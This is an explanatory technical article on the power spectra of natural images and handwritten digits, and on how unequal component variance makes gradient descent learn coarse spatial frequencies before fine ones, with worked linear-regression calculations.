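# The power spectra of natural images and the order in which neural networks learn

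## Two meanings of frequency, and the question they raise

An image classifier is a program that takes the brightness values of an image's pixels and returns a label, such as "cat" or "the digit 7". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are functions with many layers of simple arithmetic and many adjustable weights. Training adjusts these weights in small steps to reduce the network's errors on labelled examples. Early in training, a network tends to rely on coarse structure, such as the overall layout of light and dark. It uses thin edges and texture later.

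The images have a similar imbalance. In photographs and handwritten digits, coarse patterns vary much more from one image to the next than fine patterns do. Networks may learn coarse structure early because the images contain so much of it, but two other explanations also fit this observation. Telling the three explanations apart requires some Fourier analysis, a little statistics, and care with the word "frequency", which researchers use for two different things.

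### An image as a sum of waves

Take a grey image n pixels wide and n pixels high, and write I(x,y) for the brightness at column x and row y. The Fourier transform, as Fleet and Jepson (2005), in *Notes on Fourier Analysis*, describe it, rewrites the image as a weighted sum of sinusoidal waves. It is a change of basis: the waves carry exactly the information that the pixels carried. Each wave is a pattern of light and dark stripes, and a pair of whole numbers (u,v) labels it, counting how often the stripes repeat across the width and down the height. The two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform gives the weight of each wave:

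F(u,v) = (1/n) Σₓ Σᵧ I(x,y) e^(−2πi(ux+vy)/n)

Textbooks differ on the factor in front. With 1/n the transform preserves lengths, which will save some bookkeeping below.

F(u,v) is a complex number. Its size |F(u,v)| is the wave's amplitude, or how strong the stripes are, and its angle is the wave's phase, which determines where the stripes sit in the image. The spatial frequency of the wave is f = √(u²+v²), with u and v running from about −n/2 to n/2. Values outside this range aren't needed, because a wave that repeats n−1 times across n pixels has the same values at those pixels as one that repeats once in the opposite direction.

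MIT's *2D Fourier Transforms 1* (2025), a set of lecture slides, shows that when an image has the same brightness everywhere, only F(0,0) is non-zero, because there are no stripes to describe. A single bright pixel on a black background has the same amplitude at every frequency. A tiny, sharp feature therefore contains both coarse and fine waves, whereas in a smooth blob the fine waves are weaker than the coarse ones. For even n, the wave with u = v = n/2 is a checkerboard, in which neighbouring pixels alternate between light and dark, and no pattern on the grid has a higher spatial frequency. In a 32-pixel image, it repeats 16 times in each direction.

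What people see in an image depends more on its phases than on its amplitudes. In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) swapped the amplitudes of a bird photograph and a snake photograph while leaving the phases in place. Each hybrid looks like a noisy version of the picture that supplied the phases.

Power is squared amplitude. Averaging |F(u,v)|² over a set of images gives the set's power spectrum, with one number per wave. Researchers usually reduce this to a simple curve by averaging again over all the waves in a ring of roughly equal f, as *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation* (Simoncelli and Olshausen, 2001) explains. The ring average discards orientation, so it cannot show whether horizontal stripes are stronger than vertical ones. For natural images, the curve falls steeply, approximately as a power law 1/f^α.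 The total power in a ring falls more slowly, because the curve shows average power per wave and outer rings contain more waves, roughly in proportion to f.

### Why the principal components of images are waves

There is a second way to describe how a set of images varies, and it makes no mention of waves. Simoncelli and Olshausen illustrate it with images of only two pixels. Suppose that each pixel's brightness, measured from its average, has variance 1, and that the two pixels have a correlation of 0.9 because neighbouring points in a scene tend to be similarly lit. (The numbers are for illustration.) The covariance matrix collects these facts:

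Σ = [ 1  0.9 ; 0.9  1 ]

Plotted as points in a plane, the images form a long, thin cloud along the diagonal. Along the cloud's long axis, both pixels brighten together, and the variance is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. Along its short axis, one pixel brightens as the other darkens, and the variance is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. These axes are the principal components. The images' coordinates along them are uncorrelated, although the pixel values are correlated.

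The procedure is the same for images of n² pixels. We list each image's pixel values in a vector **x**, subtract the average image, and form the matrix Σ whose entry Σᵢⱼ is the average product of pixels i and j. The principal components are the unit vectors **w** that satisfy Σ**w** = λ**w**. The eigenvalue λ is the variance of the images along **w**.

In the two-pixel case the components were "both the same" and "one up, one down", which are precisely the constant wave and the alternating wave. That is no accident of small numbers. It follows from an assumption called stationarity: the covariance of two pixels depends only on the displacement between them, and not on where in the image they lie. Write it c(i−j), and take one row of N pixels for simplicity, with the right end joined to the left. Apply the covariance matrix to a wave of frequency k:

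Σⱼ c(i−j) e^(2πikj/N) = [ Σ_τ c(τ) e^(−2πikτ/N) ] e^(2πiki/N)

(The i that multiplies 2π in the exponents is the imaginary unit; elsewhere i is the pixel's position.) The covariance matrix only multiplies the wave by the factor in square brackets, which does not depend on position. So the wave is an eigenvector, and the factor is its eigenvalue λₖ. This happens because applying a stationary covariance matrix to a wave adds up shifted copies of it, and shifting a wave only multiplies it by a constant. The same argument works in two dimensions, with rows and columns taken together.

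Ricci and colleagues prove the companion fact. Under the same assumption the Fourier coefficients of different waves are uncorrelated, and the variance of each equals its mean squared amplitude. With the 1/n convention used above,

λ(u,v) = average of |F(u,v)|²

for every wave, once the mean image has been subtracted. The power spectrum is therefore the list of principal-component variances, sorted by spatial frequency. Anything that a theory says about directions of large variance becomes a statement about strong spatial frequencies. Phase has dropped out entirely: for stationary images the amplitudes fix all the correlations between pairs of pixels, and phases affect only relations that involve more pixels than two.

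Real images do not obey the assumption exactly. The left edge of a photograph does not continue at its right edge, sky tends to be at the top, and a centred handwritten digit leaves the corners blank. Without the wrap-around, the waves are eigenvectors only in the limit of large images, and *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) cautions that the quality of the approximation for small patches is not easy to establish. In practice, the approximation seems decent. In *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, Torralba and Weiss (2026) examined the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They picked 32 squared Fourier coefficients at random and found that their covariance matrix was close to diagonal, as the theory predicts.

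They found much the same for fractal noise, which looks nothing like a photograph. The components are therefore wave-shaped because of stationarity, regardless of what the images contain, as *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* also points out. The order of the variances, however, is particular to natural images. *Spectral Networks and Locally Connected Networks on Graphs* (2013) explains that nearby pixels are more alike than distant ones, so power falls with frequency and the principal components run essentially from coarse to fine.

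### Gradient descent

Training needs a loss L, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are, for instance the average squared difference between outputs and labels. The gradient of L records how the loss would change with a small change in each weight. Gradient descent moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss,

w ← w − η ∂L/∂w,

where η is the learning rate, and then repeats, often many thousands of times. Practitioners usually estimate the gradient from a small random batch of images at each step, which is stochastic gradient descent.

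Since each training step is small, the network passes through a long series of intermediate functions. "Learning order" means the order in which parts of the final behaviour appear in that series. Some may be in place after a hundred steps, while others take a hundred thousand. In the simplest network, a weighted sum of the inputs, the gradient for each weight is the error multiplied by that weight's input, so inputs that vary strongly produce larger gradients. This suggests that the spectrum of the images could determine the order of learning.

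### Spatial frequency and function frequency

So far "frequency" has meant spatial frequency, a property of images. Much of the literature on learning order instead concerns response frequency, or function frequency, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) define in *Frequency Principle* as a property of the mapping from inputs to outputs. For the 28-by-28 images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, that mapping is a function of 784 variables, one per pixel. This function also has a Fourier transform, taken over the 784-dimensional space of possible images rather than over positions in one image. If the function has strong high frequencies, its output can change a lot when a pixel's brightness changes a little. Their frequency principle states that networks often fit the low function frequencies of a target before the high ones. It does not cover the spatial frequencies of the images.

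Two toy tasks pull the definitions apart.

In the first, every image is a uniform grey square at one of 256 brightness levels, and the label flips at each step: level 0 is class A, level 1 is class B, level 2 is class A, and so on. The images contain no detail, so they all have spatial frequency zero. But the output of the function the network has to learn changes 255 times as brightness goes from black to white, the most that 256 levels allow. This function should be very hard to learn for a network with a bias towards smooth functions.

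In the second task the images contain all spatial frequencies at equal strength, and the label is the sign of the checkerboard component,

s = Σₓ Σᵧ (−1)^(x+y) I(x,y).

The relevant information is now at the highest spatial frequency the grid can represent. But the function is about as simple as a classifier can be, because it only compares one weighted sum of the pixels with one threshold. Its output changes once, as s goes from negative to positive. The jump at the threshold contributes some high function frequencies, but most of the function's strength is in the low ones. The function would therefore be easy to learn for a network that favoured smooth functions, but hard for one that favoured coarse image patterns.

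The strengths in the second task are equal because a very faint checkerboard could raise the function frequency. Images with opposite labels could then lie close together in pixel space, and the network's output would have to change from one answer to the other over a short distance. The two meanings of frequency are distinct, but the variance of a component links them, and in real images the fine components are the faint ones.

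Some researchers conflate the two meanings of frequency. *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) distinguishes the two definitions, then applies a single principle to both: networks fit low frequencies before high ones. He, Hu and colleagues object to this in *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization* (2024). They say that misconceptions about the two frequencies are widespread, and that "low first" is a claim about function frequency that does not carry over to images.

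### Three rival answers

Why, then, do networks trained on ordinary images tend to learn coarse structure first?

1. **The spectrum of the data causes it.** Gradient descent moves fastest along input directions of large variance, whatever the labels are, and in natural images those directions are coarse waves.

2. **The network's own bias causes it.** Networks fit smooth functions first, as the frequency principle states. For this to produce an order in spatial frequency, the coarse part of an image must also be related to its label by a smoother function than the fine part is.

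3. **What separates the classes causes it.** Networks first use whichever spatial frequencies best distinguish the labels, and in natural images these happen to be mostly low.

The third answer is easy to confuse with the first, since both place the cause in the data. Pinson, Lenaerts and Ginis (2023), in *Linear CNNs Discover the Statistical Structure of the Dataset*, studied linear convolutional networks, which slide a filter across the image and have no non-linear steps. Their theory relies on the correlation between labels and pixels, which amounts to the average image of each class. A pattern can vary greatly across images and still vanish from those averages. Suppose every image has strong random shading, unrelated to its class, plus weak, fine stripes that are light-dark in one class and dark-light in the other. Most of the power is then at coarse scales, but the class averages differ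 only in the stripes. If overall variance sets the order of learning, the network should first learn to ignore the shading and only then make progress on the stripes. The stripes should instead drive learning from the start if class differences set the order.

Ordinary photographs do not offer such clean cases. He and colleagues, who side with Pinson's account, concede that low frequencies usually contribute most to the class structure of real datasets too, so networks would learn them first in most cases anyway. Settling the matter therefore requires training networks on altered images. The obvious alteration is whitening, which rescales the data so that every component has the same variance and the spectrum becomes flat. If networks still learned low frequencies first, variance alone could hardly be the cause. If that order disappeared, the result would be harder to interpret, because whitening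 also shrinks the coarse differences between class averages relative to the fine ones and alters how sharply the label changes with distance in pixel space.

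## The power law in photographs and handwritten digits

How much whitening alters a set of images depends on how uneven their power spectrum was to begin with. In photographs the unevenness is large, and it follows a simple rule. The average power of a wave with spatial frequency f is roughly

P(f) = A / f^α, with α close to 2.

The constant A grows with the overall contrast of the images. On logarithmic axes, the law plots as a straight line with slope −α. If α is 2, doubling the spatial frequency cuts the power to a quarter, and a wave that repeats 16 times across the image has 1/256 of the power of a wave that repeats once.

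### Why some papers give an exponent of 1

Many papers instead quote an exponent near 1, usually because they report amplitude, which falls as 1/f^(α/2). Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, described amplitudes that fell roughly as 1/f and pointed out that power therefore fell as 1/f². Billock (2000), in *Neural acclimation to 1/f spatial frequency spectra in natural images*, gives average amplitude exponents of 1.05 to 1.20, which correspond to α between 2.1 and 2.4.

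Papers sometimes label amplitude as power. Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022), in *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, write that the power of natural images falls with an exponent of about 1. But their curves show standard deviations, which are amplitudes, and an exponent of 1 would be expected for amplitudes.

Anyone who mistakes an amplitude exponent for a power exponent will badly misjudge the balance between coarse and fine detail. An octave is a doubling of frequency, such as from 4 to 8 cycles per image. Each octave contains about four times as many waves as the octave below it, because the waves fill a two-dimensional plane. With α = 2, each wave has a quarter of the power of a wave one octave below, so the two factors cancel and every octave has the same total power. With α = 1, each wave has half the power, so the total doubles from one octave to the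 next. The finest of four octaves would then hold 8/15 of the variance, and the images would vary mostly in fine detail.

### What researchers have measured

Field photographed six scenes in England and Greece on black-and-white film, avoiding buildings and roads, and digitised each at 256 by 256 pixels. Lenses and film blur fine detail, which makes a spectrum look steeper than it is. To correct for this, Field measured how the same equipment recorded a point of light. After this correction, all six amplitude spectra had a slope of roughly −1. Six pictures are too few to establish a law, and Field did not claim that they did.

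Ruderman and Bialek, in *Statistics of Natural Images*, used 70 photographs of a New Jersey wood in spring, 45 taken with a wide lens covering 15 degrees of the visual field and 25 with a long lens covering 3 degrees. The spectra from the two lenses overlapped and lined up, forming a straight line over a roughly 300-fold range of spatial frequency, with an exponent of 1.81. The scenes were much alike, however, because the photographers kept nearby objects out of the frame and held the camera nearly level to avoid sky and ground.

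The van Hateren database, a much larger collection, contains just over 4,000 calibrated outdoor images. Reinhard, Shirley and Troscianko (2001), in *Natural image statistics for computer graphics*, quote a mean exponent of 1.87 for the database, and found 1.88 in a random sample of 133 of its images. They also collected computer-generated pictures, mostly of indoor scenes, and got values slightly closer to 2.

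| Source | Images | Exponent as reported | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | 6 rural scenes | about 1, amplitude | about 2 |
| Ruderman and Bialek | 70 woodland views | 1.81 ± 0.01, power | 1.81 |
| Reinhard and colleagues | van Hateren database | 1.87 ± 0.43, power | 1.87 |
| Reinhard and colleagues | 133 images from that database | 1.88 ± 0.42, power | 1.88 |
| Reinhard and colleagues | 30 detailed and 18 simpler computer-generated scenes | 1.92 and 1.97, power | 1.92 and 1.97 |
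| Billock | range of published averages | 1.05 to 1.20, amplitude | 2.1 to 2.4 |

Other kinds of pictures also follow the power law. Van Hateren mentions similar results by Burton and Moorhead (1987), and by Huang and Turcotte (1990) for satellite images of the Earth's surface. Reinhard and colleagues cite several more studies, including Tolhurst, Tadmor and Chiao (1992), and describe the differences between the reported slopes as subtle.

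The ± signs in the table mean different things. Ruderman and Bialek's 0.01 is the uncertainty of a line fitted to the average spectrum of all their images. The 0.43 for the van Hateren database is a standard deviation across individual images, so a picture with an exponent of 1.5 or 2.3 is quite ordinary. *Natural image statistics and visual processing* (van der Schaaf, 1998) also found that both the total power and its dependence on spatial frequency vary considerably from image to image. The variation in total power, which amounts to contrast, was more informative than the variation in frequency dependence.

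This variation in exponents matters for a training set because the set's covariance depends on the average power at each frequency, not on the average exponent. Suppose two images have equal power at f = 1 and exponents of 1.46 and 2.30, one standard deviation either side of 1.88. At f = 16 the first has ten times the power of the second, so it dominates the average there. Their average power falls between f = 1 and f = 16 as if the exponent were about 1.68. A varied collection of images can therefore have a flatter spectrum than a typical image in it.

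Power also depends on orientation. Reinhard and colleagues found peaks near the horizontal and vertical directions in the van Hateren images, and mentioned the horizon and tree trunks as likely reasons. Principal components are therefore only approximately ordered from coarse to fine. A wave at f = 5 can have more variance than a wave at f = 4 if its orientation has more than (5/4)² ≈ 1.56 times the power of the other wave's orientation at the same frequency.

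The spectrum also depends on the type of scene, which is the subject of Torralba and Oliva's *Statistics of Natural Image Categories* (2003). Reinhard and colleagues note that the statistics of sky are very different from those of trees, and that scenes with man-made objects have a slightly different slope. Field says that the night sky and a field of grass should depart from the law altogether. Stars are points of light, which have a flat spectrum. Blades of grass seen from above are all about the same width, so one scale stands out.

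### Scale invariance and the number 2

The usual explanation of the power law is that natural images have no special scale. Walking towards a wall makes every pattern on it larger in the visual field, which moves its power to lower spatial frequencies. Ruderman and Bialek point out that a large set of scenes contains objects at all distances, so no angular size should be special. Statistics are scale invariant if they stay the same when every image is enlarged or reduced.

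Field shows how this leads to an exponent of 2. The power between frequencies f and nf is the power per wave, P, multiplied by the number of waves, which near frequency s is proportional to the circumference 2πs. If the total is to be the same wherever the band starts, then

∫ from f to nf of P(s) 2πs ds = K for every f.

Differentiating both sides with respect to f gives n²f P(nf) − f P(f) = 0, so P(nf) = P(f)/n². Only P = A/f² satisfies this for every n. The exponent 2 equals the number of dimensions of the image. For a single row of pixels, the factor 2πs is absent, so the same condition gives 1/f.

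This condition is stricter than scale invariance has to be. Simoncelli and Olshausen require only that the spectrum keep its shape under rescaling, which is true of a power law with any exponent. For the exponent to be exactly 2, the contrast in a band must also stay the same. Ruderman and Bialek's images of woods meet only the weaker condition, because with α = 1.81 each octave holds 2^0.19 ≈ 1.14 times the power of the octave below.

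Ruderman and Bialek also tested scale invariance without using the spectrum. They averaged the contrast over blocks of pixels, from 2 by 2 up to 32 by 32, and compared the histograms. After they divided out the spread of each histogram, the shapes coincided. This is decent evidence for scale invariance in woodland, but dividing out the spread means the test can't show whether contrast stays constant across block sizes.

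But scale invariance is closer to a description than a cause. Something about the physical world has to produce it, and researchers agree less about what that is.

### Edges, or objects of many sizes

One proposal attributes the power law to edges. Brightness jumps across a sharp edge, and the Fourier transform of a jump has amplitude proportional to 1/f and therefore power proportional to 1/f². Photographs contain many edges, so the explanation seems persuasive.

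This argument is less persuasive after the ring average. The waves that make up a straight edge all run perpendicular to it, so they occupy one orientation. A ring's circumference grows in proportion to f, so that orientation takes up a shrinking share of the ring. Averaged over all orientations, the power of a single long edge falls as 1/f³. The power of a compact shape of width r also falls as 1/f³ at frequencies well above 1/r, but is roughly level below about 1/r.

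A mixture of sizes brings the exponent back to 2. Suppose that the number of shapes with widths between r and r + dr is proportional to dr/r³, so that each octave of sizes covers the same total area. A shape's power at low frequencies is proportional to its squared area, r⁴, and at high frequencies to r⁴/(rf)³. Adding the contributions at a given f gives

∫ from 0 to 1/f of r⁴ · r⁻³ dr + ∫ from 1/f to ∞ of r⁴(rf)⁻³ · r⁻³ dr = 1/(2f²) + 1/f².

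Both terms fall as 1/f². The edges are still necessary because they produce the large shapes' high-frequency power, but the distribution of sizes determines the exponent. Simoncelli and Olshausen attribute a similar view to Ruderman (1997) and to Lee and Mumford (1999), who explain the spectrum by the sizes and distances of objects.

The calculation adds shapes together, but real objects hide one another. "Dead leaves" models account for this by dropping opaque shapes at random so that they cover one another, like leaves on the ground. If the sizes of the shapes have no preferred scale, the resulting pile has none either, apart from the limits set by the largest and smallest shapes.

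Researchers disagree about how specific the distribution of object sizes must be. Balboa, Tyler and Grzywacz (2001) argued that a 1/f amplitude spectrum does not require the number of objects to scale in this way. Over a limited range of frequencies, several mixtures of sizes can produce lines that look straight on logarithmic axes, so a straight line is weak evidence for any one of them.

Reinhard and colleagues' experiments with computer graphics suggest that geometry affects the exponent more than lighting does. They rendered the same detailed room with lights of different sizes, softening or sharpening the shadows, and the exponent stayed between 2.35 and 2.37. Light bouncing between surfaces changed it by 5.5 per cent. Changing the roughness of artificial mountains, however, moved it from 1.40 to 2.40. The experiments covered only one room and one family of mountains, but the difference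 is large enough to take seriously.

For learning from pairwise correlations, which depend only on the spectrum itself, the cause hardly matters.

### Where the variance is in a 32-pixel image

A small calculation shows how lopsided a 1/f² spectrum is. Take grey images of 32 by 32 pixels, the size of the pictures in CIFAR-10, and remove the mean so that the constant wave has no variance. Let every other wave have variance exactly 1/f². There are 1,023 of them, and 794 have frequencies from 1 to 16. (The other 229 are diagonal waves in the corners of the frequency plane, with f up to 22.6. They add only about 3 per cent to the total variance, so the calculation leaves them out.)

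Frequencies 1 to 16 span four octaves. By the argument above, each octave should hold a quarter of the variance. Counting the waves on the actual grid gives nearly that, with a small surplus in the coarsest octave:

| Spatial frequency | Number of waves | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 up to 2 | 8 | 30% |
| 2 up to 4 | 36 | 25% |
| 4 up to 8 | 148 | 23% |
| 8 to 16 | 602 | 22% |

The octaves have almost equal variance but contain very different numbers of waves. The 48 waves with f at most 4 hold 56 per cent of the variance, and the rest is spread over nearly 750 waves. Any single wave of fine detail therefore has very little variance. The variance of each wave, rather than of each octave, will determine learning times.

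The share held by the coarser two octaves depends on α and is about 1/(1 + 4^(2−α)). This is 32 per cent for α = 1.46 and 60 per cent for α = 2.30, so ordinary variation between photographs can put the larger share in either the coarser or the finer octaves. In all these cases the variance per wave still falls with frequency.

Statisticians usually number principal components by rank, from the largest variance to the smallest. Converting frequency to rank takes one step. The number of waves with frequency at most f is roughly the area of a disc of radius f, so a wave at frequency f has rank k ≈ πf². Its variance is then

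λ ≈ A/f² ≈ πA/k.

Variance falls roughly as 1/rank. At f = 4, for instance, the rank is about 48 and the variance is 1/16 of the largest, close to π/48. For other exponents, λ is proportional to k^(−α/2). This is another reason an exponent of 1 appears in papers about image spectra, since a log-log plot of eigenvalue against rank has a slope of −1 when the power spectrum has a slope of −2.

The participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², estimates how many components contribute appreciably to the variance. It equals the number of components if they all have the same variance, and 1 if a single component has all the variance. In the 32-pixel example it is about 70, out of more than 1,000 components. Ricci and colleagues note that such measures stay bounded, however many components there are, if the eigenvalues λ fall faster than 1/rank, and they place natural images in that regime. A spectral exponent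 of exactly 2 is on the border of the regime, where the ratio keeps growing with image size, but only as the square of its logarithm.

In larger images, the variance is concentrated in an even smaller share of the waves. If frequencies run from 1 to some maximum, the halfway point on the octave scale is the square root of the maximum. For a photograph 224 pixels wide, a common input size for networks trained on the ImageNet collection, the maximum is 112 and the halfway point is about 10.6. About 350 of the roughly 39,000 waves inside the disc would then hold half of the variance, which is less than 1 per cent of them, compared with 6 per cent at 32 pixels.

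Colour triples the number of components but does not change the pattern much. Reinhard and colleagues mention evidence that the spectra of colour channels are similar to the brightness spectrum.

### What cameras and software do to the spectrum

Training images have usually been captured by a camera, encoded in a file format and resized at least once. Each step can alter the high frequencies of the spectrum, where there is little power to begin with.

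Slight lens blur lowers the power of fine waves, while random sensor noise raises it. If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, it adds the same power at every frequency. This added power is negligible at f = 1 but can level off the curve near the highest frequency the pixel grid can represent. Reinhard and colleagues used windows 512 pixels wide, in which frequencies reach 256, and fitted their lines only to the lowest 127 because of noise, lens blur and aliasing.

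The Fourier transform also adds an artefact because it treats opposite sides of an image as joined, so any mismatch between them acts like a sharp edge. To suppress this, Reinhard and colleagues faded each image out towards a circular boundary before transforming it. Networks are trained on images without this fading, so published spectra and the component variances of a training set may not agree exactly.

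Reinhard and colleagues also tested several common manipulations, using one rendered picture with an exponent of 2.36:

- Saving it as a GIF or a JPEG changed the exponent by less than 1 per cent, unless the software also smoothed the image. Smoothing removes fine detail, and the exponent changed in proportion to the amount of it.
- Gamma correction, a non-linear adjustment of brightness for display, had only a weak effect, the largest when it strongly darkened the picture.
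- Rendering with one light sample per pixel instead of 64 lowered the exponent from 2.36 to 2.23. With too few samples, fine patterns show up as false coarser ones, which is aliasing.

The JPEG result is only partly reassuring. JPEG compression saves space mainly by discarding fine detail, and the fit left out the upper half of the frequency range. A compressed file could therefore lose much of the detail in that half without affecting the measured slope.

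Resizing needs more care than compression. Shrinking a photograph properly removes the highest frequencies and leaves the rest unchanged, measured in cycles per image, so a 1/f² spectrum keeps its shape but covers fewer octaves. If the software drops pixels without smoothing first, aliasing flattens the curve, and if it smooths too much, the curve bends down at high frequencies. Enlarging an image cannot create new detail, so doubling its width leaves the new top octave nearly empty. The spectrum of a dataset that mixes enlarged and reduced photographs would therefore depend partly on how they were resized.

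### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Godfrey and colleagues computed the variance of each Fourier component for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNette, a set of ten easily recognised ImageNet classes. In both, the variance was heavily concentrated at low spatial frequencies. They also found that covariances between different components were small enough to neglect. This agrees with Torralba and Weiss's test on CIFAR-10 and supports treating the waves as principal components.

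They describe the fall with a formula that treats the two directions separately:

λ(u,v) ≈ γ′ / (|u|^a + |v|^b),

where γ′ is a constant, and a and b are exponents for horizontal and vertical frequency. With a = b = 2 this becomes γ′/f², the law for photographs in general. They show the measurements as curves and do not report fitted values of a and b for either dataset, so their results establish the direction and rough shape of the decline but not a precise exponent. For CIFAR-10 an exponent would be a shaky number anyway. Its images span only four octaves, the lowest contains eight waves, and the highest is the one that resizing affects most.

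Ricci and colleagues studied closer views by cutting patches of several sizes from photographs of cotton fabric. The power again approximately followed a power law, and larger patches had larger variances at coarse scales. A texture has no horizon and no objects at different distances, so the steep fall in power evidently doesn't require an image of a whole scene.

The 32-pixel example is therefore a reasonable first model for CIFAR-10, although the true exponent may differ from 2 by a few tenths and the components are only approximately waves.

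### Are handwritten digits the same?

The arguments for a power law in photographs apply only weakly to MNIST. A handwritten digit is one object, at one distance, drawn with a pen. The makers of MNIST scaled each digit to fit a 20-by-20-pixel box, then centred it by its centre of mass in a 28-by-28 image. So the digits have a typical overall size and stroke width, and scale invariance rules out such preferred scales.

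A simple model shows what to expect. Take a long, straight stroke of width w. If it were infinitely thin, the waves across it would all be equally strong, but they would share one orientation, so the ring average would fall as 1/f. A real stroke has a width, and waves shorter than that width largely cancel out within it. Together these give

P(f) ∝ (1/f) · [sin(πwf/28) / (πwf/28)]²

for an image 28 pixels wide. With w = 3 pixels, the local slope on logarithmic axes is −1.3 at f = 2, −2.4 at f = 4 and −4.9 at f = 6. At f = 28/3 ≈ 9.3 the power reaches zero, because exactly one wavelength fits across the stroke. In a real dataset, strokes of different widths and curvatures would blur that zero into a dip or remove it. They would not straighten the curve. A line fitted through all of it might well have a slope near −2, but the number would be an average over a bend.

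Rescaling the MNIST digits turned their hard black-and-white outlines into soft grey ones, which further lowers the power of the finest waves. Centring the digits affects the coarsest waves, because the phase of a wave much longer than the digit depends almost entirely on the position of the digit's centre of mass, which is the same in every MNIST image. The longest waves are therefore similar in all the images, and subtracting the average image removes much of their power. The remaining power at f = 1 comes from differences in shape, slant and amount of ink.

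For these reasons, the spectrum of MNIST is better described as a steep fall than as a power law. It is shallow at the coarse end and gets steeper towards the fine end. A simulation that uses an exponent of 2 for the digits over the whole range would probably give their finest components far too much variance.

The principal components of handwritten digits also look less like waves than those of photographs do. Because the borders are blank, the components occupy only the middle of the image, like waves seen through a soft-edged window. Each pixel that is black in every image has no variance and so adds a direction whose eigenvalue is exactly zero, whereas the eigenvalues in a power law are always positive.

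## How unequal variance sets the speed of learning

A network learns nothing from a pixel that is black in every training image, because the gradient for that pixel's weight is always zero. If the pixel varies slightly, the weight changes slowly. For the simplest network, a short calculation gives the exact speed.

### Linear regression, one component at a time

Suppose that the network's output is a weighted sum of the pixels, **w**·**x**, and that the label y is a number, such as +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. Subtract the averages from the images and the labels, and take half the average squared error as the loss:

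L = ½ ⟨(**w**·**x** − y)²⟩

The angle brackets stand for an average over the training images. The gradient is

∂L/∂**w** = ⟨(**w**·**x** − y) **x**⟩ = Σ**w** − **q**,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the pixels and **q** = ⟨y**x**⟩ lists the covariance of the label with each pixel. At the best possible weights, **b**, the gradient is zero, so Σ**b** = **q**. Write **v** = **w** − **b** for the distance still to go. A step of gradient descent then changes it by

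**v** ← **v** − ηΣ**v**.

Now measure **v** along the principal components. The covariance matrix multiplies the j-th coordinate by λⱼ and does not mix it with the others, so each coordinate follows its own rule:

vⱼ ← (1 − ηλⱼ) vⱼ, and after k steps vⱼ(k) = (1 − ηλⱼ)^k vⱼ(0).

When ηλⱼ is small, 1 − ηλⱼ is very nearly e^(−ηλⱼ). With training time defined as t = ηk, the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, this gives

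vⱼ(t) = vⱼ(0) e^(−λⱼt).

Le Cun, Kanter and Solla (1990) derived this result for a single linear unit in *Second Order Properties of Error Surfaces*. The error along a component shrinks by a factor of e, about 2.7, every 1/(ηλ) steps, so the time needed to remove any given fraction of it, such as half or 99 per cent, is proportional to 1/λ. The labels determine where the weights end up, through **b**, but don't affect what fraction of the way each weight has come at a given time.

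For images whose components are waves with variance λ = A/f^α, the time to learn each wave is therefore proportional to f^α/A. More contrast (a larger A) speeds up the learning of all waves by the same factor. The exponent α determines how far the fine waves lag behind the coarse ones.

In the 32-pixel example, a wave at f = 16 therefore takes 256 times as long to learn as a wave at f = 1. With a learning rate of 0.01, the numbers are:

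| Spatial frequency | Variance | Steps to remove 99% of the error | Error left after 460 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 460 | 1% |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1,800 | 32% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 7,400 | 75% |
| 8 | 1/64 | 29,000 | 93% |
| 16 | 1/256 | 118,000 | 98% |

The network has nearly finished learning the coarsest waves when it has barely started on the finest, with no sharp boundary between the two groups. At time t, the error has shrunk by at least a factor of e for waves with frequency f up to √t, so achieving the same reduction at twice the frequency takes four times as much training.

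The gap in learning time between coarse and fine detail may be wider in real images than in the idealised case. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) measured the covariance of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and fitted a slope of −1.35 to the eigenvalues against rank, on logarithmic axes, between ranks 11 and 200. α is twice the steepness of this slope, or about 2.7, so learning times would differ 50-fold between ranks 11 and 200, compared with 18-fold in the idealised case. The slope depends on the range of ranks fitted, so extrapolating it to the finest waves would be risky. *The Underlying Scaling Laws and Universal Statistical Structure of Complex Datasets* (2023) describes many datasets in which a few large eigenvalues stand apart from a long power-law bulk, which is followed by a tail of very small ones.

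### Why a higher learning rate doesn't rescue the fine waves

A higher learning rate speeds up every component, so it might seem that one could simply raise it until the fine waves learned quickly. The coarse waves prevent this. If ηλ is greater than 2, the factor 1 − ηλ is less than −1, which means that each step overshoots the target and lands further away on the other side. Training is stable only if ηλ < 2 for every component, and the largest eigenvalue sets the limit for all of them:

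η < 2/λ_max.

In the 32-pixel example, λ_max is 1. With η = 2.1, the error at f = 1 changes sign and grows by 10 per cent at every step, reaching nearly 14,000 times its original size after 100 steps. With η = 1, gradient descent removes that error in a single step but needs almost 1,200 steps to remove 99 per cent of the error at f = 16. The ratio λ_max/λ_min limits how quickly gradient descent can reduce the error at all frequencies, and changing the learning rate does not change this ratio.

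The coarse-to-fine order assumes a learning rate well below the limit. *Why Momentum Really Works*, an online article on optimisation, shows that the rate with the fastest guaranteed convergence is 2/(λ_min + λ_max), about 1.99 here. At that rate, the strongest and weakest components converge equally slowly. The wave at f = 1 overshoots back and forth, losing less than 1 per cent of its error per step, and the waves in between finish first. The article also analyses momentum, a common modification that adds a fading sum of earlier gradients to each step. With the best settings, the number of steps grows with the square root of λ_max/λ_min, which is 16 in the example, rather than with the ratio itself, which is 256.

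Subtracting the average image also affects the speed of learning. Le Cun and colleagues showed that N independent inputs with mean m and variance v have one isolated eigenvalue, Nm² + v, for the direction in which all inputs rise together. For 1,024 pixels with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, Nm² is 256. With the same pixel variance and a 1/f² spectrum, the strongest wave would have an eigenvalue of about 3. Leaving the mean in place would therefore lower the limit on the learning rate about 80-fold and slow the learning of every wave accordingly.

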